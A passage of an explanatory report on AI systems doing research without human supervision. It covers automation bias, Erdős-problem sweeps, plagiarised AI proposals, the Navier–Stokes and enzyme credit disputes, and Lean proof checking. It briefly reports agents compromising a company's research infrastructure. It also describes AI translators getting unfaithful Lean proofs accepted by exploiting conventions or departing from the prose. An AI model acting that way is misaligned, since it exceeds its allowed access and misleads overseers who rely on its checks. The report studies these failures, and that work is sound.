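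An AI system that has learned from public text will tend to be weakest on subjects with little public text. Zhu and colleagues' four datasets included population registers from Qing-dynasty China. A search of the medical database PubMed returned two papers for these registers and 18,601 for the widely used UK Biobank. The unsupervised version failed in 88 percent of its runs on the registers and in 64 to 72 percent on the other three datasets. With human approvals and fixed programs, the failure rate on the registers was 16 percent. One unusual dataset is weak evidence, and PubMed is a poor guide to how much historians have written about the registers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the supervisor supplied knowledge that the model lacked.

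Better records would help more than a second AI system with the same training, which would probably have the same gaps. Gao and colleagues' agents keep a shared list of the approaches they tried and rejected, with their reasons, which human researchers rarely publish. Such a list could eventually record some of what a supervisor now remembers, though only about work the agents have done.

### Stopping the work and answering for it

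If nobody is watching, a project that becomes dangerous will continue until it finishes or another safeguard stops it. Even a supervised system can do a lot before anyone notices a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down its model-training service, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release.

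A second AI system can watch continuously, which no person can do, and a model may refuse a hazardous request at the outset. But many automatic safeguards in research systems address dangers other than the misuse of findings. Liu and colleagues' system cuts off network access during experiments and blocks certain commands, which protects the computer and the integrity of the results but does not assess what somebody could do with a correct finding. A monitor for misuse would need enough knowledge to recognise a hazard and the authority to halt the run.

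Answering for a result is the function a second AI system is least able to perform. It could explain a paper or correct an error, but it has no career or reputation that it must protect, and sanctions depend on having something to lose. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the papers of reviewers they caught breaking the conference's rules on AI use. A person or company can still accept responsibility for unsupervised work, as OpenAI did for its mathematical results in August. However, someone who did not follow the work has to rely on the same checks as any other reader, and is poorly placed to say how many other analyses the system tried.

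### When supervisors don't check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when contrary evidence is available. It is the main reason to doubt supervision as a safeguard, because a supervisor who approves everything makes it look as if someone has checked the work.

Direct evidence from scientists is still limited. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) observed three teams, twelve AI researchers in total, who had 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 exchanges with the tools. The teams accepted the output in one exchange, modified it in five and rejected it in none, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Two teams independently admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team noticed the danger and stopped using AI to design its experiment.

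The missing records may partly reflect overloaded observers, and anyone with 100 minutes to write a paper might skip checks. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of the deadline. Its results do fit those of a wider review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Sankaran and Banerjee cite. In that review, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the result varied by task.

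People who are supposed to provide independent judgement sometimes hand it to a machine, even when the rules forbid it. A larger sample comes from ICML, which randomly assigned some of its reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work. In a survey afterwards, Kim and colleagues found that 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban had used AI anyway. Under the looser policy, 36.5 percent admitted at least one forbidden use, often because of their workload or because they were unsure where the limits lay.

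However, acceptance rates under the two policies were within half a percentage point of each other, even though 91.5 percent of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an earlier observational analysis that suggested reviewers were more lenient when they used AI. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. That analysis had to infer which reviewers used AI, so the randomised result deserves more weight. Neither study tested whether the reviewers' decisions were right, which a test of automation bias would need to do.

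Human checking can also be poor for reasons that have little to do with AI. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted into a paper. A supervisor knows a project better than a reviewer does, but has more and more work to check. At OpenAI, agents now run for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Even if researchers did nothing but supervise, they would have only about 2.6 hours for each eight-hour agent workday.

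Some mathematics seems to need no supervisor. If nearly every paper in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt, as the company says, and a given proof is correct, then a supervisor was not needed to establish the theorem. For a well-known open problem, earlier mathematicians had already done part of the supervisor's work by posing the question and showing why it mattered. The main loss is that nobody may have understood the argument when it was published, which leaves readers to work it out.

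### Which functions end with supervision

Checking is already weak in AI-assisted research, where supervisors and reviewers miss errors and sometimes delegate their judgement to AI. Removing them makes this problem worse. Responsibility is also weakening even while people are still involved. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI help reduced people's sense of ownership of their work and could shift accountability towards the machine. However, careful automatic checks may catch invented numbers or identical results better than an inattentive person.

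Other functions require a supervisor to be present during the work. A supervisor who knows the field's unwritten history can tell an agent that it has given up too early, or halt a project when an intermediate result reveals a danger. Someone who sees only the finished paper is too late to do either. A person can still choose the question for an unsupervised system, unless the system sets its own agenda.

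Doing without a supervising researcher therefore matters less for a famous conjecture, whose proof others can check, than for an open-ended experimental project, where an early mistake can affect all the later work, or for hazardous research, where a result may be harmful as soon as it exists.

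## How original research differs from plausible output

A reader who receives a paper from an unsupervised system usually has only the text to judge it by. The text is a poor guide, because a language model can write a confident abstract and a tidy proof even when the research behind them is unsound. The reader has to ask whether the claim is correct, whether it is new, whether it answers the intended question, and whether it matters.

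A text can pass some of these tests and fail others. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first complete proof in 1995.

- Correctness: a one-page proof of the theorem that divides by zero halfway through may be new, and it addresses an important question, but it proves nothing.
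- Novelty: a reworded version of Wiles's proof is correct and important, but mathematicians have had that proof for three decades.
- Intended question: 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a valid answer if someone asks for a solution in "whole numbers", but that person almost certainly meant positive ones.
- Importance: the product of two random 50-digit numbers is probably new, and a calculator with enough digits will get it right, but nobody needs it.

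An original result is correct, was not already known, and answers the intended question, though it may be unimportant. Plausible output is text that looks like a research result, but nobody has established that it is correct or new.

The tests also need different evidence. Novelty, unlike the correctness of a proof, depends on everything other people have written. One forgotten paper can refute a claim of novelty, so no search can fully confirm it. The intended question may be known only to the person who asked it.

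### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures scattered across papers and letters, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. The site marks each problem as open or solved, but "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one, which is only weak evidence that the problem is unsolved.

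This label contributed to the false claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that the model had "found" solutions, a word that can mean either devising a proof or locating one. The model had located them in the literature, so they fell short as original research only because they were not new. Weil deleted the post after a backlash. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), in a chapter by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, lists the ten problems and ten more on which the model had located partial progress.

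A team led by Google DeepMind then applied all four tests to a much larger set of answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how the team ran its agent Aletheia on the 700 problems still marked open in December 2025. A verifier built into the agent discarded most of its answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, narrowed the rest to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

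| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new answers, in whole or in part | 5 |
| Answers substantial enough for a research paper by themselves | 0 |

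Wrong proofs were the largest group of failures, but 50 of the 63 correct answers addressed the wrong question. The agent had often chosen a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Better instructions would prevent many of these failures, but not all. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as the site stated it, and the solution was not trivial. The site had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then realised that Erdős had misstated the problem.

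The slowest part of Feng and colleagues' project on Erdős problems was finding out whether a correct answer was new and addressed the right problem. At one stage nine solutions looked new, but the number fell to five as the team searched further and consulted other experts. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one problem, though its authors apparently did not know they had solved an Erdős problem. The team therefore treats its count of new solutions as an upper limit.

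Problem 397 shows that formally checking a proof reveals little about whether the result is new. Aletheia found a counterexample, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one with the help of Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the problem to a 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, an origin that checking each line of the proof would not reveal.

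Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when a model reproduces something from its training data without acknowledging it. They read Aletheia's reasoning records for three rediscovered solutions and found no direct copying, but the model could still have learned the solutions, or discussions of them, during training. A person may also forget where an idea came from, but has read far less than a model and can often help trace it.

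Even the five apparently new solutions were of modest importance, and some were at the level of a graduate-level exercise. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had already found many of these solutions but hadn't thought them worth publishing. But the best of the five, for problem 1051, led to a research paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it together.

This low yield is weak evidence of what current systems can do. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Bloom had listed a month earlier among his ten favourite Erdős problems. The sweep is better evidence of how much work checking takes. A stronger model will produce fewer wrong proofs, but somebody will still have to search the literature and work out what Erdős meant.

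### How experts rate AI ideas

In the experimental sciences, nobody can fully judge a research idea until someone has carried it out, but researchers have tried to measure the novelty of AI ideas by asking experts to rate written proposals. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

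In one study, 49 researchers were each paid to write a proposal, and an AI agent produced 49 proposals on the same topics. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved related papers, generated thousands of short ideas and ranked the best in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers could not recognise the AI's by their prose. On a ten-point scale, the AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but chance could explain that difference.

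The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

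The overall scores that reviewers gave closely followed novelty and excitement but had almost no relation to feasibility, so a proposal could do well by sounding novel even if it would be hard to carry out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when researchers carried the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an AI idea or a human one from the earlier study, without saying which. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 experts then reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from.

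| Mean score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, chance could explain that final gap. The experiment is therefore evidence that AI ideas looked better on paper than they proved to be, but it doesn't show that they were worse than human ideas.

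Novelty ratings most likely fell because the first reviewers were partly rating how novel a proposal sounded, while the second group could see what each idea involved once someone had written the code. Running an experiment cannot change whether anyone has had the idea before, and the central methods had stayed the same. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the gap may be smaller for current systems. But novelty is still hard to rate from a description, and most automated systems select their ideas when a description is all they have.

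### AI proposals traced to earlier papers

The reviewers in the first experiment judged how novel each idea seemed, and some cited earlier work against it, but they were not told to assume that an idea might have been copied. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to make that assumption while examining 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals produced with the code of Si and colleagues, four examples that the same team had published, and ten papers from Sakana's AI Scientist.

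The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm the match. Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24 percent. The figure would rise to 36 percent if it included cases in which the authors could not be reached.

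One of the published examples was a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An existing paper had used the same construction under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the proposal matched that paper piece by piece. Reviewers in the earlier study had missed the match. A search for "resonance graph" would be unlikely to turn up the original paper, because the proposal had replaced the phrase needed to find it.

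Experts told to look for copying may overestimate it. In four cases the earlier authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, though the confirmed figures account for this. Gupta and Pruthi did not have the experts examine human proposals in the same way, so the study cannot establish that AI systems copy more often than people do.

Gupta and Pruthi found that software had trouble tracing copied research ideas to their sources. They had GPT-4o disguise the contents of 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copying 89 percent of the time when it was given the source, but only 51 percent of the time when it had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the search engine that Sakana's system also uses. In a smaller test of 36 copied proposals, neither Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, nor the academic search system OpenScholar caught any.

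Automated reviewers may not catch research that lacks novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

### New results with uncredited ideas

A result can be new even when an important part of its argument is not. Wood, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, said the AI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture did not credit very similar ideas that she and others had recognised in the literature. In her view, a person who knew those earlier results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice.

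The complaints became sharper in August 2026, when OpenAI released its ten results. Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* reports that the one on sphere packing broke a barrier that had stood for 48 years. The mathematician Miller complained that the proof presented his 2016 argument as new. Within a week of the release, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported wider unhappiness with the company's approach. An anonymous web summary, *OpenAI's Astra AI Model Accused of Plagiarism in Mathematical Breakthroughs*, mentions a similar complaint about a group-theory result and a 2019 paper, but it is weak evidence.

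Even if Miller is right, the bound on sphere packing can still be new, because nobody had proved it before. His complaint is about who deserves credit for the method. A citation could fix that, whereas a claim to have solved a problem that was already solved has to be withdrawn. Missing credit also makes the work harder to check, because specialists who know where an argument came from can compare it with the original and see which step is new.

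### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem concerns unpublished work, so no literature search could have found it. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a continuous fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Mathematicians have since tried to find out whether it stays smooth forever or may reach a "blow-up", when the equations give part of the fluid infinite speed.

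The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling any of four precise versions of the question. Two versions allow a smoothly varying outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had proved a blow-up with such a force, both in infinite space and in a space that repeats like a tiled pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours.

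This answers the question as the prize rules define it, though critics have pointed to a mismatch between the paper and its Lean code. It does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which many people would consider the natural question.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related equations. By 15 August they had proved blow-ups with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and for the Boussinesq equations. They built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster credits. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Alpöge worked for Anthropic but took part in his spare time.

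The two sides' accounts differ on how OpenAI came to the problem:

- On 3 September, Buckmaster contacted a mathematician at OpenAI. Rumours were spreading that Anthropic had solved a famous problem, and he wanted to explain that they probably referred to his own project.
- On 6 September, he learned in conversations with Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, that the company had a proof for Navier–Stokes. It used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing.
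- Buckmaster says that Bubeck offered to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result, but only if Alpöge was not an author.
- On 7 September, Buckmaster published about 245 pages of rough drafts with a statement accusing OpenAI. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI used his Codex sessions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI розв'язала задачу на мільйон і потрапила в гучний науковий скандал*, OpenAI replied that its developers and agents had no direct access to user data, but that it could not completely rule out the use of de-identified data from its products. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* notes that the company trains its models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out. TNW cautions that the allegations about private conversations come from one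 participant and that nobody independent has confirmed them.

On either account the Navier–Stokes result was new, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved it. It is unclear how much their work helped OpenAI's agents. The company may have heard only a rumour that somebody had made progress, which would still have helped it decide where to spend a large computing budget. It may have learned which approach was working. Or a model may have learned from the sessions themselves, though there is no public evidence of this.

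Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that the company broke an academic norm even if it copied nothing. It reports that OpenAI began work after hearing rumours. Mathematicians consider it bad form to rush to finish first after hearing of a colleague's promising early results. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, worries that researchers will stop sharing conjectures if a rumour can prompt a technology company to spend millions to overtake them.

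A supervisor could at least say what the team had heard and when. That is harder with a swarm of agents, which in this case exchanged almost three million messages. Even reading all of them would not reveal what the underlying model had learned during training.

### The enzyme dispute

Two weeks later a similar dispute began in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that the company said Claude had made with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers have turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for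 a closer look. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, a series of short DNA repeats sat beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein.

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system.

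A group at the University of Copenhagen disputes that the discovery was independent. Mestre, a scientist there, said his team had studied the system for four years and had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denies that this explains its result.

Both sides may be describing their own work accurately. The Copenhagen group could have known about the system first, and the agents could have found it separately, since they were searching DNA data for unusual patterns. Anthropic's chief executive said that a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. Only someone with access to Anthropic's training data could investigate whether the Copenhagen group's conversations had reached the model.

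It is also not yet clear how important the finding is. Nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the preprint when Anthropic announced it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said they deserved further investigation. The observation is promising, but his comments are far from confirming a new gene-editing tool.

TNW uses the Navier–Stokes case to raise the general question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished results. At present, they have to trust the company. The risk begins when a person types an idea into an assistant, so it already exists in assisted research. Unsupervised systems make it more serious because they could turn an idea that reaches them into a finished result within days, before the people who had it first have written it up.

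### Whether recombining known ideas is original

Critics of AI research often argue that language models only recombine what people have already written, and that recombination is not original. The unit-distance disproof is a good test of this argument. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*. The model found an arrangement in which the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power 1 + *δ*, with *δ* about 0.014, whereas the conjecture allowed no fixed *δ* above zero. Each time the number of points doubles, the number of pairs is multiplied by 2 × 2^*δ*, which is roughly 1 percent more than double.

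The proof does recombine known ideas. An Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews concludes that the model drew on several areas of mathematics without inventing any genuinely new technique. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the main tools had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades. But the mathematicians involved had considered it far-fetched to use them on a basic problem about points in a plane.

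Bloom says that to find the proof, a person would have needed a long time to spend on the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving his construction into other number systems, and knowledge of a specialised theory. Even then, the obvious generalisation fails. Will Sawin of Princeton University explains that taking ever larger pieces of one number system only leads back to Erdős's old bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems at each step. The ingredients had all been public for decades, but nobody had combined them this way.

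Most human research papers also apply a known technique to a new case. Buckmaster and Alpöge, for example, extended a method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If originality required a new technique, much of the human literature would not count as original. Relying on known techniques therefore does not show that an AI result is unoriginal, unless the particular combination was already known.

The reply does not justify every recombination, though. Some of the proposals that Gupta and Pruthi counted as plagiarised also combined two or three earlier works. Unlike the unit-distance disproof, which established something that none of its ingredients had established separately, these proposals had not yet produced any result. They also credited none of their sources. According to Wood, the disproof also had gaps in its credits, but OpenAI published it with a companion paper in which nine outside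 mathematicians checked the argument and commented on it.

There is also some evidence that AI systems recombine ideas within a narrow range. In the 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, the agent generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals were more tightly clustered than those of human papers on the same topics. Both results come from one 2024 model and a few simple prompts, and titles reveal little about methods. If newer systems show the same pattern, a thousand runs of one system will produce far fewer than a thousand different ideas, and many of the resulting papers will have to be checked for novelty against one another as well as against the human literature.

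## Checking AI proofs by computer

A proof assistant can check mathematics that is too long for people to check reliably. The best-known case before AI was the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Thomas Hales's proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on a computer to check 23,000 inequalities. Lee (2026) writes in *Mathematics, AI, and Formalization* that the journal *Annals of Mathematics* finally accepted the proof with only 99 percent certainty that it was correct. Hales and 22 collaborators then rewrote the proof for two proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light, and finished in 2014. The rewrite took about 20 work-years, according to The Indian Express.

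AI has made formalisation, the translation of mathematics into a proof assistant's language, much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week to formalise. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes problem would have taken one person more than three years, even if its pages were as easy as a textbook's. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, produced and verified a version in the proof assistant Lean in 17 hours, according to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

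If a proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms of mathematics. The check does not show that the formal statement is the one people had in mind, or that the paper published alongside the code is correct.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean treats a proof as a computer program. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A proof that A implies B is a program that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof that every whole number has some property is a program that takes a number and returns a proof that that number has it. Lean checks a proof by mechanically checking that the program has the right type.

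A simple example is the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. The statement and its proof take four lines:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

- Line 1 names the theorem and introduces four natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).
- Line 2 contains the assumptions, with the labels `ha` and `hb`: *a* is twice *m*, and *b* is twice *n*. This makes *a* and *b* even.
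- Line 3 contains the conclusion, that *a* + *b* is twice *m* + *n* and therefore even. The statement ends at `:=`, and `by` introduces the instructions for building the proof.
- Line 4 is the proof. The instruction `rw` (rewrite) replaces *a* with 2*m* and *b* with 2*n*, so that the goal becomes 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). It then uses `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem from Lean's library that multiplies out the brackets. The two sides are now identical, which completes the proof.

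If the author forgot `hb` in the last line, Lean would report an error, because it would still have *b* on one side and 2*n* on the other.

Instructions such as `rw`, called tactics, are programs that try to build a proof. Some tactics are long and complicated enough to contain bugs. These bugs rarely affect correctness, because Lean passes the proof to its kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel should reject any wrong proof the tactic produces.

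Research mathematics also needs many definitions. Most Lean projects take theirs from mathlib, a shared library that volunteers began in 2017. By February 2026, according to Lee, it had about 1.8 million lines of code and almost 600 contributors. A Lean theorem about fluids uses mathlib's definitions of derivatives and integrals, so its meaning depends on code that its author did not write.

### What a compiled file guarantees

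When a Lean file compiles, the formal statement of each theorem in it follows logically from Lean's axioms, provided that four conditions hold:

- The proof has no placeholders. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is convenient for unfinished work. The file then compiles with a warning, even if the theorem is false.
- The proof uses no extra axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one to a file. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones.
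- The reader has the right version of the library. Definitions can change between versions of mathlib, so a project has to record which one it used.
- The kernel is correct. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that a bug in the kernel could let invalid reasoning through.

A kernel bug may be a slightly greater concern with AI than with human authors. A person who formalises a proof usually starts from an argument they already believe, whereas an AI system that tries thousands of files and keeps whichever one compiles could find and exploit a bug without anyone intending it.

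If these conditions hold, the guarantee is very strong. One of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 contained a sign error, which also invalidated two papers that depended on it. A person can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean would have rejected a formal version of that step. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. But Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quoted the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink as saying he did not think anyone had completely verified the proof by reading it.

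### When Lean proves the wrong theorem

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, imagine a system that translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean but replaces "odd" with "prime". Both statements can be proved, so the file compiles, but it proves the wrong theorem.

A translation can also be wrong because its assumptions contradict each other. If the theorem about even numbers also assumed that *a* < 0, it would apply to no numbers, because no natural number is less than zero. Lean would then accept a proof of any conclusion, including that *a* + *b* is odd. The contradiction is obvious here, but it may not be in a theorem with a dozen technical assumptions.

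Definitions are harder to check because they can differ from ordinary usage in ways that aren't visible in the theorem. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so mathlib defines division by zero to give zero. Lean users can therefore prove that 1/0 = 0, a "junk" theorem that critics of formal checking often cite. Experienced users know these conventions and rule out the awkward cases, but an AI system can use such a convention to get a bad translation accepted.

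Bastounis and colleagues give an example of this. Let *N* be the smallest natural number *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *N* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. Suppose a textbook nevertheless defines *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and claims that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The claim is about a number that does not exist, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate it.

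The Lean version compiles anyway. It defines *N* with a library function called `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set here is empty, so Lean takes *N* to be 0 and *r* to be 1 without warning. A careful translator could have used `Nat.find`, which also returns the smallest member but requires a proof that one exists. Nobody could have supplied that proof, so the file would not have compiled.

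These problems also occur in practice. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems) in about 500,000 lines of code. Lean users soon disputed the claim in an online discussion, which Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta said it had formalised 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurate one. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry, the system had proved exactly the results already in mathlib. These comments concern individual books, and nobody appears to have audited the whole collection. But Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mostly with other AI systems, and those checks missed errors that specialists noticed quickly.

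Even a faithful translation leaves open whether the theorem is new or important, as with Erdős problem 397.

### When the formal proof differs from the prose

Even if the formal statement is exactly right, the Lean proof may have little to do with the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two tasks, both called autoformalisation. In the easier task, the AI system starts with a correct Lean statement of the theorem and a prose proof, and has to produce a Lean proof that compiles. In the harder one, the system has to translate every definition, statement and argument in a text without changing its meaning, and only this task can show that the prose proof is correct.

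They demonstrate the difference with a cubic polynomial, *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1, which is true. They then wrote a false proof of it:

1. The polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1.
2. Therefore *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².
3. Both factors are nonnegative when *x* is at least −1, so *p*(*x*) is too.

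The proof swaps the single and double roots. The double root is at 1, so the correct factorisation is *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. The last step is also wrong, since *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof with the correct roots. Anyone who saw only the prose proof and heard that Lean had accepted the translation would probably conclude that the prose was right.

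A typical system translates a prose proof into Lean and revises the translation until it compiles. It does not check that the result matches the prose. If the prose contains a mistake, a faithful translation of the mistaken step will not compile, so the system can succeed only by departing from the text. Using compilation as the test therefore favours unfaithful translations in the cases where a reader most needs to hear about an error.

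The same thing can happen to a correct argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a valid proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing to more convenient coordinates, and it returned a shorter proof without that step. Lee describes two runs of AxiomProver, a system from his company Axiom Math, on a theorem about prime numbers. One run formalised a classical theorem that was missing from mathlib, while the other proved only the consequence it needed. A theorem usually has many proofs, and a system that can use any of them will often use the one that is easiest to express in Lean.

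### The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper together with a Lean version. The online repository describes the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. That description can be accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily take the word to include the intermediate steps.

Bastounis and colleagues found that some of these steps do not match. Their simplest example, Lemma 8.6, concerns functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join up. Let *F* be a smooth function of this kind with an average value of zero, and let *D* stand for differentiation in one fixed direction (the paper calls it *N*). The lemma is about reversing *D*, that is, finding the function *D*⁻¹*F* whose derivative in that direction is *F*. It gives a limit on how large this function and its derivatives can be:

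- Paper: ‖*D*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖*D*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

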